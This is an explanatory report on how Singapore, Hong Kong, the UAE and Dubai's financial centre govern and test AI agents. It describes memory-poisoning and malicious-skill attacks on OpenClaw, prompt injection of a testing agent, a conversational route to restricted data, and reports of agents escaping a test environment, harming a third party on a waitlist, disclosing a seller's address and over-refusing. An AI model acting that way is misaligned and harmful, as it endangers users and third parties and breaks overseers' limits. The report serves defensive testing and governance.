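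Tencent, the Chinese technology company, tries to avoid tiring reviewers by asking for fewer approvals. Its coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without permission. It needs approval to change files, and that approval lasts only for the session. It also needs approval to run commands, but the user can make that approval permanent for a particular project or command. Network requests need approval too, and rules determine whether the agent may use an external tool freely, must ask first or may not use it. CodeBuddy explains the effects of any complicated command it proposes in plain language.

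Dayos sorts an agent's work by task, so an entire type of ticket can be off limits, while Tencent sorts mainly by operation, so changing a file requires the same default approval in a trivial prototype as in a payment system. Sorting by operation suits programmers, whose tasks are too varied to list in advance. Users and organisations can adjust Tencent's defaults, and Tencent advises stricter settings for projects with sensitive data or live systems. However, this flexibility gives the people whom approvals slow down some power to remove them. Permanently approving commands is also risky, because commands can do more damage than many file edits, so Tencent monitors for suspicious variations. If a user has permanently approved a command that fetches documentation, CodeBuddy can still ask for approval again when a similar command would also write an unexpected file.

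### Technical controls

IMDA prefers limits that the surrounding system enforces to instructions in a prompt, particularly for high-risk actions. If a retailer's prompt tells an agent never to delete customer records, the agent will usually obey, but it may lose track of the instruction or follow a contrary one from an attacker. If the agent's account has no permission to delete records, any attempt will fail. IMDA also notes that a company can apply a system rule consistently, whereas different users write different prompts. Similarly, if an agent must follow certain steps in order, building that order into the software is more reliable than describing it to the model.

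Terminal 3, a data privacy company based in Hong Kong, applies this principle to an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential stating which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware holds the salaries and bank details, and the agent receives only reference numbers and simple flags. The hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. An attacker who takes control of the agent therefore cannot get bank details from it.

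System limits only prevent what someone has anticipated and can express as a rule. Terminal 3's cap would stop an excessive transfer but could still let through an incorrect payment below it. Harmful text is also hard to define in advance, so IMDA accepts that another model may be the best way to detect it. Its sample controls for planning rely heavily on prompts, such as asking the agent to check its plan against the user's instructions, and to summarise the task and request clarification before starting. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review.

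IMDA recommends that tools have strict input formats and that users be able to take over from the agent to type a password. It also recommends that agents connect only to approved servers, run code in a sandbox, and send each other structured messages, because free text can carry unintended instructions. Other controls, such as a limit on how often an agent can use a tool, apply while the agent is running.

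IMDA asks deployers to test an agent's whole workflow before launch, using methods that Singapore's separate testing guides describe in more detail. It then recommends a gradual release, because no test can cover everything an agent will meet. For example, in October 2025 GovTech gave two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, only to its own employees. The agents could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, and could work only on less critical systems with lower levels of data access. GovTech used this phase to build central logging and a safer way to connect tools. It released a third agent, Claude Code, in April 2026, and is now extending access to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow. It also found that people were approving too many harmless commands, so it let users choose a sandbox where agents could run some commands without asking.

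Deployers should record what agents do after launch and decide in advance how to respond to each kind of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious one may require stopping the agent until a person has investigated. Logs should be impossible to delete, so that evidence of a failure survives. IMDA acknowledges that agents produce more records than people can easily read, and suggests using statistical methods or other agents to find anomalies. A monitoring agent can also make mistakes, so IMDA still wants some human review.

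Version 1.5 also covers changes to a working system, because a small change to one agent can affect every agent that depends on it. Rewording a prompt may need only a light review, while replacing the model or increasing an agent's autonomy may need a full one. A change that affects high-stakes decisions may require a new risk assessment.

### What users need to know

The fourth dimension divides users into those who deal with an organisation's agent, such as a customer asking a retailer for a refund, and those who use agents in their own work. IMDA says the retailer should tell the customer at the start that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, how it uses personal data, and which person to contact if something goes wrong. Workday, a business software company, tells users in factsheets that its recruiting agent can compare candidates with a job's requirements but cannot make hiring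 or promotion decisions.

Employees who work with agents also need training to recognise common failures, such as an agent repeating the same step after an error, and to know which data they must not give an agent. Version 1.5 expanded the advice on what IMDA calls *tradecraft*, the basic skills that staff may lose when agents take over entry-level work. If an agent handles every routine refund, new employees may never learn to process one, and the retailer will struggle to issue refunds when the agent fails. Reviewers who have never done the work are also less likely to notice mistakes at the checkpoints. IMDA asks organisations to identify each job's core skills and give staff enough training and experience to keep them.

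### OpenClaw, an agent with few built-in limits

This advice is hard to apply to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant released in November 2025. OpenClaw takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, remembers earlier work, and can read files and run programs. It began as a hobby project with few security controls. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), published six days before version 1.5 of the framework, applies the four dimensions to OpenClaw and draws on trials by GovTech, CSA, Microsoft, Tencent and others.

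By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 security vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, including over 100 rated high and over 10 rated critical. By default, the agent can open any file that its user can, including stored passwords and access keys. In a shared Slack channel, it may take instructions from anyone present. Users can extend it with downloadable "skills", but some contain malware. The security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills in OpenClaw's public marketplace on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February.

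OpenClaw's long-term memory creates a less obvious danger, because an attacker can plant instructions in it that do nothing until later. One instruction might be to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and another might be to send any such collection to an outside backup. Each seems reasonable alone, but together they make the agent send the company's financial data to the attacker. Restarting the agent does not help because the instructions remain in its memory.

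IMDA advises people not to use the open-source version of OpenClaw for critical systems, financial transactions or sensitive data, but it does not tell them to avoid OpenClaw altogether. It recommends running the software on a separate device or cloud machine. Several agents with narrow roles are safer than one with access to everything. A person should approve payments, important deletions and messages sent on an organisation's behalf, and the system should enforce that approval where possible.

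The technical advice is more specific than the framework. The off switch, the logs and the controls on outgoing connections should be kept where the agent cannot change them. The agent should send requests with placeholder credentials, which a separate service replaces with real ones, so the agent never sees a password. Users should ask the agent to do forbidden things and check that it fails. They should also move its logs, because restarting the computer empties the default folder. After an attack, they should rebuild the agent's environment from a clean copy, and may also need to restore its memory and connected services.

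A company with a security team can follow this advice, but many individuals cannot. OpenClaw became popular partly because it was easy to set up and had broad access from the start, and the recommended precautions remove much of that convenience. IMDA acknowledges the trade-off and says users should accept the risks of broad access deliberately, not because they overlooked the default settings. It also calls for stronger safeguards in companies than in personal experiments. CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* directs readers to the same case study.

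### What the framework leaves open

The framework leaves most decisions to the deployer. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes actions but does not say how large a refund must be to count as high-stakes. It suggests things to test but requires no particular test or score. It advises organisations to set up ways of reporting failures but does not require them to report incidents to the government. The framework is soft law, so it carries no penalties. Organisations adopt the controls they choose, then judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

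There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, since a refund limit that suits a jeweller would be far too high for a café, and a required test could soon be out of date. But without thresholds, it is hard to say whether anyone has followed the framework. The law firm Baker McKenzie advises organisations to compare their controls with IMDA's recommendations. A company that does so can list the measures it has adopted, but it has no pass mark to measure them against. Two companies could both say they follow the framework while one requires approval for refunds above $50 and the other only for refunds above $50,000.

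Because the framework focuses on deployers, it also gives model developers little advice on how to train or test a model, even though it includes them in the chain of responsibility. A deployer can restrict an agent that is vulnerable to prompt injection, but it cannot make the underlying model more resistant. It also cannot be certain why an agent acted as it did because, as IMDA warns, a model's written reasoning may not be a faithful explanation. The advice is therefore better at limiting the damage from a flawed model than at getting developers to fix it.

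### More technical guidance from CSA and GovTech

IMDA refers readers to two other Singaporean documents for fuller lists of controls. One is CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI, which concentrates on attackers and which IMDA still cited as a draft in version 1.5. IMDA adapted parts of its own account of how agents fail from the addendum, and recommends the addendum for threat modelling and taint tracing. *Threat modelling* means working out the specific steps an attacker might take. *Taint tracing* means following untrusted data through the system to see what it could affect. A retailer might trace a customer's email from the inbox into the agent's memory and then to the tool that issues refunds, and add a check before the refund. The Agentic Framework also covers staff losing their skills and agents treating customers unfairly without any attacker's involvement, neither of which these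 methods would reveal.

GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework also covers safety, and gives organisations a more systematic way to identify risks. It classifies agents by 13 capabilities, including running code, making business transactions and sending official communications, instead of listing every tool. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) explains that many tools do the same thing, such as searching the web, while a single tool may allow many actions. Rules for each tool would be too detailed and would soon go out of date.

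To record a risk, an organisation identifies where it comes from, how the failure happens and what harm results. The source may be one of the 13 capabilities, one of four components such as memory, or one of three design features such as access controls. The agent may fail on its own, be manipulated from outside, or use a faulty tool or resource. The harm falls into one of nine categories. For example, web access may let a malicious site manipulate an agent into revealing data.

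These categories allow 540 combinations (20 sources × 3 types of failure × 9 harms), many of which make no sense. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This makes the list manageable, but an organisation that applies the test strictly will leave out dangers that nobody has documented yet, a real drawback with a new technology.

GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from those that come with a particular capability, and matches each risk to technical controls. An agent that can only search documents therefore needs fewer controls than one that can also make payments. Khoo and colleagues rank the controls in three levels of importance, and organisations must adopt those in the top level. This requirement is firmer than most of IMDA's advice, but organisations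 can still adapt the framework. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* describes a six-phase process, lasting 6 to 12 months, in which an organisation tailors the capabilities, risks and controls to its industry, technology and appetite for risk. A bank and a retailer could therefore set different rules for the same refund agent.

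## How do Singapore's toolkits test an agent?

The Agentic Framework advises deployers to test an agent before launch but doesn't prescribe a particular test or pass mark. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation publish more detailed methods in two software toolkits and two written guides, all voluntary. Of the toolkits, AI Verify is mainly for traditional models and Project Moonshot for language models. The Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications, completed in January 2026, covers products built on language models, such as chatbots. Only the newest guide, the Agentic Starter Kit of October 2026, deals mainly with systems that take actions.

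### Tests for models and applications

Suppose a bank uses a traditional model to predict which borrowers will default. With AI Verify, the bank can test the model for fairness, for instance by comparing how often it wrongly rejects men and women. Software cannot establish whether anyone at the bank is responsible for the model, so AI Verify also includes a checklist of company procedures based on 11 principles. One item recommends regular tests for safety and possible harms, according to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). Companies can write additional tests, and the AI Verify Foundation offers a tutorial.

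A language model can answer the same question acceptably in many ways, so its answers can't all be checked against a single correct outcome, as predictions of loan defaults can. Project Moonshot therefore offers *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of prompts with a method for scoring the answers. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, a user connects an application, enters an access key and chooses a risk to test, such as data disclosure. Some of the benchmarks come from abroad, including a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons and Meta's tests for prompt injection. IMDA also recommends *red teaming*, in which testers attack a system and adapt to its responses, because a fixed set of prompts will miss some weaknesses.

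A company that puts a language model into a hospital or bank connects it to existing data, procedures and software. Each connection can fail, so the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* recommends examining the reliability of the whole application as well as the safety of the model. IMDA wrote the first starter kit for this purpose. The Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the four risks covered by the 2025 draft as hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The final text added bias in decision-making and renamed data disclosure "data leakage".

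Testers check the application's output first, then test its components if the results are poor. For example, a retailer's chatbot might tell a customer that the return period is 60 days when it is 30. An output test reveals the wrong answer, and a component test can then show whether the chatbot retrieved an outdated policy or misread the current one. For tests of undesirable content and data leakage, IMDA also recommends checking whether the application is still helpful, because a chatbot could pass by refusing every question.

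IMDA lists ready-made benchmarks for some common situations. Several cover facts about Singapore and its law, or content that would be harmful or illegal in Southeast Asia, though most of these were still in development in January 2026. They could become one of Singapore's more distinctive exports, since the established safety benchmark on the list is for a Western context. IMDA lists no ready-made benchmark for bias or data leakage, because both depend too much on what the application does and which data it can access.

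The starter kit has no universal pass mark either. Each organisation sets its own threshold, so a company that says its chatbot passed tells customers little unless it also publishes that threshold.

### The four steps for testing an agent

IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced the Agentic Starter Kit on 14 October 2026. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA consulted government agencies, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (AsiaOne, 2026) lists the kit's four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. The kit builds on the Agentic Framework, whose chapter on testing helps show what these steps involve for, say, a retailer's refund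 agent.

To identify the risks, the retailer lists the agent's tools, data and permissions and works out what could go wrong with each. The agent might pay the wrong customer, exceed its refund limit or reveal someone else's address. If the agent can only look up orders and draft replies, the retailer can skip the payment tests and concentrate on data leakage.

**Design the tests.** IMDA suggests four things to test in an agent. The table applies them to refunds.

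| What to test | Example | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Task execution | A customer returns one of two items | The agent refunds the right item, in the right amount |
| Policy compliance | The refund is above the approval limit | The agent requests approval before paying |
| Tool calling | A customer makes an ordinary request | The agent looks up the order first, then calls the payment tool with the correct details |
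| Robustness | The payment system stops responding | The agent does not pay twice |

IMDA recommends varying the test cases and running each one several times, because an agent can respond differently to the same request. Agents that work together need testing both individually and as a group. The test environment should resemble the real one, but giving an untested agent access to live systems is risky. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The retailer could test its agent with a copy of its order database and a payment system that moves no money.

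Once the agent has run, testers analyse the results and logs. Ordinary software can check the structured parts of a log, for example to confirm that the agent sent the right order number to the payment tool, but it cannot easily judge whether the agent's explanation to the customer was fair. For unstructured material like this, IMDA suggests using people or another language model, with people reviewing some of the model's judgements. It also recommends examining each run as a whole, since a pattern may only be visible across several steps.

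Agents need monitoring and retesting because a test covers only one version of an agent in one set of conditions. The results may no longer hold after a change, such as a new model, and some problems between agents appear only after they have worked together for a while. Repeating the original tests after a change is called *regression testing*, and it can reveal whether a repair has broken something else.

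### Why the outcome is not enough

An agent's *trajectory* is the full record of its steps in one task, including its tool calls. When announcing the kit, Ng described an agent in Australia that had to book a gym class for its user. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A tester who checked only whether the agent had improved its user's chances of a place might have passed it, but a tester who read the trajectory would see the step that harmed someone else.

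In another of Ng's examples, Meta's Muse agent was handling a sale on Facebook Marketplace in Canada when it gave a buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. Finding a buyer was part of the task, but the seller had not agreed to share the address. According to Chee, tests under the Agentic Starter Kit therefore cover the information an agent accessed, the tools it used, the decisions it made along the way, and whether it kept within its permissions.

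The trajectory can also show that an agent succeeded by luck. Suppose the refund agent pays every customer who asks and looks up the order afterwards. If all the customers in a test are honest, every refund is correct and the agent gets a perfect score on outcomes. But its tool calls show that it pays before checking, so it would also pay a dishonest customer. Conversely, a good agent can fail to issue a refund because the payment system is down. If it reports the problem and stops, its trajectory shows that it did the right thing.

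Trajectories are harder to score than outcomes because an agent can often do a task correctly in several ways. The refund agent might find an order by its number or by the customer's email address, so a test that accepts only one sequence of steps would fail good runs. A better test specifies a few steps the agent must take and others it must never take. The tester also needs complete logs of each run. The tool calls in those logs are better evidence of what the agent did than its written reasoning.

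### The assurance pilot and the sandbox

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation developed much of this advice by watching companies test real products. They launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 and had paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testers by May, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025). BioSpectrum Asia reported that the deployers came from ten industries. Most of the products were not agents. The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* includes an airport's virtual concierge, a tool for summarising medical reports and a bank's internal chatbot. The only title that mentions an agentic workflow is for CheckMate's scam and fact checker, which the testing firm Advai examined.

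Even these simpler products were hard to test. Knovel Engineering, a Singapore consultancy, tested a productivity assistant for the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which develops technology for Singapore's police and other security services. The AI Verify Foundation's *HTX x Knovel* (2025) reports that the assistant often drew conclusions from its source material instead of quoting it. Some of these inferences were valuable and others were hallucinations, and the two were hard to tell apart. An automated judge that penalised every statement missing from the source would have marked down the valuable inferences too. Knovel also had difficulty assembling test data that was varied enough.

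The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) reports that participants asked for shared best practices, industry standards on what to test and how, a way to accredit testers, and more automation. The starter kits and the later accreditation programme directly address the requests for standards and accreditation.

The Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a programme for supervised trials, continued the pilot in July 2025 and particularly sought agents to test. The foundation introduces a deployer to a testing firm, which runs the tests in its own environment or the deployer's. Neither has to follow the starter kit, but the foundation wants them to explain any parts they leave out. The tester may charge a fee, and IMDA planned to fund part of the cost for some deployers. One condition was that the testing take place in Singapore, which fits the government's wish to build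 a domestic testing industry.

By May 2026 the programme had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 places, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The total appears to include the pilot, since the compendium lists 17 cases for 2025 and 13 for 2026. The newer cases include an agent for hiring and an accounting product with autonomous agents. In another, Vulcan tested a Thai company's chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. The AI Verify Foundation also reports that Fourtitude found it could not copy guardrails from one context to another. Its customer service chatbot had to handle questions about religion, race and royalty.

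These cases are useful to other testers, but they are not evidence of how safe AI products generally are, because the companies volunteered and their test results stay confidential unless they agree to share them. Participants publish only limited details, such as their methods and the difficulties they met. Sector regulators may observe unless a participant keeps them out, but the foundation does not expect them to offer any regulatory certainty. Teo's comparison with a tested IKEA sofa holds only if customers can learn the test results, which the sandbox does not guarantee.

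### Testing data boundaries at City Developments

The most informative published case is Knovel's test of CityInsights, an internal chatbot at the property group City Developments. Managers use it to ask about the company's property, financial, commercial and hospitality data. A supervisor agent checks the user's role, then passes each question to an agent for the relevant domain. Someone with access only to property data should not be able to learn a hotel's revenue.

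Knovel tested seven user accounts against each of the four domains, making 28 combinations. It asked for data the account could see, data the account could not see, and mixtures of the two. It compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. The tests covered about 1,000 interactions, and people reviewed anything suspicious.

The CityInsights chatbot generally resisted direct attempts to obtain restricted data. The AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* describes an indirect request that the chatbot refused in a new session but granted in another after several legitimate questions. Neither indirect wording nor a long conversation was enough by itself to defeat the guardrail. Knovel also offered the chatbot partly correct information and found that it sometimes confirmed or corrected it, revealing what it was supposed to withhold.

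City Developments required the system to block unauthorised requests before retrieving any data. This rule's failure suggests that it relied too heavily on agents interpreting the conversation correctly, which supports IMDA's preference for limits that the surrounding system enforces.

Knovel also found inaccuracies. For one property, the chatbot gave the average time left on leases as 0.02 years in one answer and 0.0177 in another. The second figure rounds to the first, although the case study describes the gap as more than a rounding difference. The chatbot also sometimes answered "unknown" when the figure existed, which is better evidence of inaccuracy.

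After City Developments made changes, Knovel repeated the tests. The route to restricted data was closed and the figures were consistent, but the chatbot now refused to explain how it reached its answers. City Developments had tightened the controls too far, and it learned this before launch only because Knovel retested functions that had worked before.

The project took about 50 hours of City Developments' time and 240 of Knovel's, including the retest. The case study does not report what share of the 1,000 interactions failed, and it is also an advertisement for Knovel, which sells testing. Still, it describes the failures in enough detail for another company to try the same attack on its own chatbot.

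### The trial of computer use agents

Google, CSA, GovTech and IMDA ran a trial of computer use agents for about four months from August 2025. They tried three uses in government: checking the quality of websites, testing the safety of chatbots, and helping people apply for social assistance. These agents can take so many different actions that checking a short list of tools is not enough to test them.

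The website agent found the faults the testers had planted, including inactive pages and leftover filler text. CSA's *AI Agents* (2026) concludes that such agents can also "reliably perform large-scale safety testing" of chatbots across languages and formats, though with some errors. The summary gives no error rates to support "reliably". Google, which helped lead the trial, develops AI agents and so had an interest in a favourable result.

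IMDA also reports that the agent that tested chatbots worked from screenshots and had difficulty copying long responses accurately. This is a serious weakness in a safety tester, because a harmful sentence could be in the part it copied wrongly. The agent also had to read text from chatbots that an attacker might control. When the testers built a malicious chatbot to exploit this, the agent sometimes followed the chatbot's instructions and opened arbitrary web addresses. IMDA suggests restricting the agent to a list of approved websites as one remedy.

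The social assistance trial shows the value of examining trajectories. The testers gave the agent personal details that were irrelevant to the application, to see whether it would leave them out. It included them in a significant number of cases. A completed form could therefore look like a success even though the agent had disclosed more than it needed to. Its recorded reasoning suggested that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to pass on everything it received. The developers can correct that assumption with a clearer instruction, but the first problem requires better judgement about what information each programme needs.

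### What 300 clean runs can show

Rare failures are hard to find by testing. Suppose an agent takes an unauthorised action in 1 per cent of runs, and each run is independent. The chance that it completes a 300-run test without an unauthorised action is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The same agent would take about 1,000 unauthorised actions in 100,000 real tasks.

Lower failure rates are much harder to detect, as the table shows.

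| True failure rate | Chance of 300 clean runs | Expected failures in 100,000 tasks | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 1,000 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 100 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 10 | about 30,000 |

Thus, 300 runs without a failure are reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, but almost no evidence about a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs. That rate may not matter for a duplicate email. It is intolerable if the failure is deleting a customer database, and a deployer would need tens of thousands of runs to have a good chance of seeing it once. Few companies could have people review that many trajectories.

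Automated judges make larger tests affordable, but their mistakes weaken the evidence. If an agent takes an unauthorised action in 1 per cent of runs and the judge misses half of those actions, the agent will appear to pass all 300 runs of a test about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if the judge missed none.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the agent's real work. Running the same polite refund request 300 times shows little beyond how consistently the agent handles that request. Attackers also do not choose requests at random. At City Developments, the leak required a friendly conversation followed by an indirect question, which a random sample of ordinary questions might have missed. Knovel found it by looking for ways to defeat the guardrail. Such a directed search is better for finding severe failures, but it does not show how often they would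 occur in normal use.

Testing is therefore much better at showing that an agent is usually reliable than at showing that it will never do something disastrous. Deployers get more protection against the worst outcomes by restricting which actions the agent can take. Testers then check that the restriction works, which takes far fewer runs than estimating how often the agent would try the forbidden action.

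### Accredited testers

Companies that want an outside opinion have had little guidance on which testers are competent. The AI Verify Foundation says there is no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm (EDB, *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026). Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026 to fill this gap. The first five accredited firms, named in October, were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had already tested products in the pilot or the sandbox.

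The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes the criteria for accrediting testing firms. The foundation checks a firm's technical claims against guidelines such as the starter kit for language-model applications. It also examines the firm's track record, finances and capacity to do the work, and whether its declared business matches what it can do. Applicants must commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm must reapply. The foundation can raise its requirements at each renewal as testing methods improve.

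Accreditation applies to particular testing skills, and Ng said that accredited firms cannot necessarily test every type of AI system. For example, a firm that is good at measuring hallucination in chatbots may have no experience with agents that make payments. The published criteria are for generative AI applications and mention the older starter kit, so a deployer should ask whether a firm's accreditation covers agents at all.

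Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion, a testing firm that has shown interest in the programme, said accreditation would let testers prove that they are competent and independent. The published criteria cover competence in detail but include no separate check on a tester's independence from its clients. A deployer usually chooses the tester and may pay for the work, which gives the tester a reason to avoid upsetting the deployer. Financial auditors have the same problem, so many countries regulate their relations with clients.

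The foundation says accreditation does not certify that the systems a firm tests are completely safe. An assessment covers an agreed set of risks at one point in time. It does not cover later updates, differences in how the system is deployed, or risks from connecting it to other companies' systems. Agents are especially exposed to connection risks because much of their usefulness comes from working with other systems. If an accredited firm approves the retailer's refund agent in March and the payment provider changes its software in April, the retailer has to decide whether the March result still applies.

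## What have other small jurisdictions done about AI agents?

Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Dubai's financial centre and Malta lack the market power to export their rules, and each has approached AI differently from Singapore. Hong Kong's privacy regulator has written guidance on how an existing law applies to AI agents. The UAE has ordered its government bodies to start using agents. Dubai's financial centre, which makes its own commercial laws, has had binding rules for autonomous systems since 2023. Malta opened a certification scheme for AI in 2019, before the others acted, but none of its current schemes is specific to agents.

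### Hong Kong: guidance attached to a privacy law

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD) oversees Hong Kong's Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance. PCPD (2026) warned the public about OpenClaw and similar agents on 16 March, two months before IMDA published its case study of the same software. The PCPD published fuller guidance on 25 August, supplementing a general framework on AI and personal data from June 2024. *Hong Kong's new Guidance on protecting personal data privacy in agentic AI*, by the law firm Reed Smith, describes the August guidance as the regulator's first publication on agents alone.

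The August guidance by PCPD (2026), *Protecting Personal Data Privacy in the Use of Agentic AI*, makes nine recommendations, most of which explain one of the ordinance's six data protection principles. For example, a Hong Kong retailer that uses an agent to handle refunds should not let it collect customers' identity card numbers just because they might be useful later. The retailer needs consent before the agent uses refund emails for an unrelated purpose, and it should set a date for deleting personal data from the agent's memory. Customers also have a right to see and correct their data, which is harder to honour when several agents have passed copies to each other. PCPD therefore advises organisations to choose agents designed with this right in mind.

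The security advice overlaps heavily with Singapore's. PCPD recommends giving an agent the fewest permissions it needs, running it apart from other systems, and logging its actions. It also recommends that people keep the final decision over "high-stakes, irreversible or atypical actions", such as permanently deleting personal data. A checklist covers each stage from choosing an agent to removing it, and marks which steps apply to organisations and which to individuals. The last stage is to stop the agent, save any data worth keeping and clean up the environment it ran in.

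PCPD acknowledges that its checklist drew on security guidelines for AI agents that TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, had published only a month earlier. It cites the same guidelines for its definition of agentic AI. None of the guidance's nine footnotes mentions Singapore, although IMDA had published its Agentic Framework seven months before the guidance came out. Both agencies use the same three triggers for human approval (high stakes, irreversibility and unusual behaviour), but this is weak evidence that PCPD's staff read the framework, because the first two are obvious choices and both agencies could have taken all three from elsewhere. The evidence of mainland Chinese influence is much stronger. Hong Kong is part of China and has its own reasons to align with Chinese standards, so other small jurisdictions may not make the same choice.

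The guidance is not law, but Linklaters, another law firm, reads it as a signal of what the regulator considers compliant. This gives it more force than Singapore's framework has on its own. A retailer that ignores the advice on retention periods may be breaking the ordinance, which already forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. Digital Watch's *Hong Kong checks AI privacy compliance across sectors* reports that PCPD checked 60 organisations' use of AI and found no contravention. Those checks began in January 2026 and covered AI in general, so they do not show whether anyone follows the August advice on agents.

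Relying on a privacy law also limits what the regulator can cover. If an agent pays the wrong supplier or deletes a company's software, the mistake may involve no personal data. PCPD tells organisations to test an agent's safety and reliability before using it, but the guidance includes no method for doing so.

Other Hong Kong bodies have written about AI more generally. The Digital Policy Office, which supported the agent guidance, has an Ethical AI Framework for organisations that use AI. In April 2025, the Hong Kong Government announced a guideline on generative AI for developers, service providers and users. All this work is mainly meant to encourage adoption within Hong Kong. According to the University of Hong Kong notice *Protecting Personal Data Privacy in the Use of Agentic AI* (2026), PCPD published its agent guidance to support the government's "AI+" policy of spreading the technology.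 The guidance's licence lets anyone adapt the text with credit, so another government could reuse it without asking. Hong Kong also has wider ambitions. Cheung's *Pragmatic Approach in AI Governance* (2026) presents it as a future global hub for AI development, but a hub can attract companies and researchers without persuading other governments to change their rules.

### The UAE: a duty to use agents

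In April 2026 the UAE's government announced a framework for deploying AI agents, which it billed as a world first. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* sets a target of deploying agents across half of government sectors and operations within two years. The framework requires government bodies to use agents, but it places no duties on private companies and gives them no guidance.

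Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* reports that the first four agents in the UAE's federal project, unveiled in May, cover procurement, tax auditing, customer happiness and technical support. In June the government announced 90-day sprints for 50 federal bodies to develop more. The project's principle is "human leads, AI enables", and its plans include a way of classifying tasks.

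The National Committee for Agentic AI has also written a guide for officials who design public services around agents. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) explains that a resident should be able to state a need in ordinary words. The agent then finds the right service, collects the available information, takes the actions it is authorized to take and follows the request through. The guide also covers privacy and access to human help, but the official English summary mentions no tests. The guide is available only in Arabic, which suits its intended readers and might help it reach other Arab governments, but most of the audience that Singapore writes for can't read it.

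A numerical target with a deadline rewards deployment, whether or not the controls are ready. Singapore's GovTech, by contrast, widened access to its coding agents gradually. Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* quotes experts who warn that the UAE's governance has to move from policy documents to operational controls. If the programme works, it could influence other governments in a way that guidance does not. Few governments have run agents in tax auditing, so a record of how often the agents made mistakes would interest others if the UAE published it in full, including the failures.

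Dubai, one of the UAE's seven emirates, also runs a voluntary scheme, the Dubai AI Seal, for companies that sell AI. Each company that earns the seal gets a serial number that buyers can check online. Baker McKenzie describes the seal as a way for buyers to identify reliable AI experts when buying services. The seal applies to the company as a whole, so buyers still have to find out whether a particular agent is safe to connect to their accounts.

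### Dubai's financial centre: a binding rule

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) is a business district with its own data protection law. The DIFC Authority proposed its *Amended Data Protection Regulations* (2023) in April 2023 and enacted them on 1 September. Regulation 10 covers personal data in "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems". It was written for AI in general, at a time when few companies used agents, but parts of the text fit agents well.

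AGORA's *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10* (2023), an unofficial copy of the text, defines a system as something that can process personal data for purposes, or reasons for using the data, that people define, that the system defines itself, or both. Suppose a bank gives an agent the job of answering customers' questions, and the agent starts rating customers by how likely they are to leave. The agent has defined a new purpose. The regulation allows this only if the new purpose follows from principles people have defined and stays within constraints they have set. The bank must also tell users, when they first use the agent, whether it can define its own purposes and within what limits.

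Regulation 10 is also unusually clear about who is responsible. A deployer is anyone under whose authority or for whose benefit the system runs, or anyone who benefits from its output, even if another company operates it and decides what it does with the data. The law treats the deployer as the *controller*, which is responsible for the use of personal data, and the company operating the system for it as a *processor*. A bank that uses an agent bought from a vendor is therefore still responsible for how the agent uses personal data. Singapore's ministry has promised to study possible gaps in accountability of this kind, and DIFC has closed at least part of the gap, though only where personal data is involved.

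Some of the other duties are harder to meet. On request, a deployer or operator must show evidence of an algorithm that makes the system seek human intervention when its use of data might have an unfair or discriminatory effect. An engineer can easily program an agent to stop before a payment above $1,000, but to stop before an unfair decision, the agent must first recognise that the decision may be unfair. An agent that could do so reliably would need much less supervision. Companies may shorten or redact this evidence to protect their intellectual property, but the Commissioner of Data Protection can demand the full version.

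The strictest rules are for certain processing that the data protection law classes as high-risk. Nobody may use or sell a system for it commercially unless all four of these conditions hold:

- The commissioner has set audit and certification requirements for such systems.
- The system meets them.
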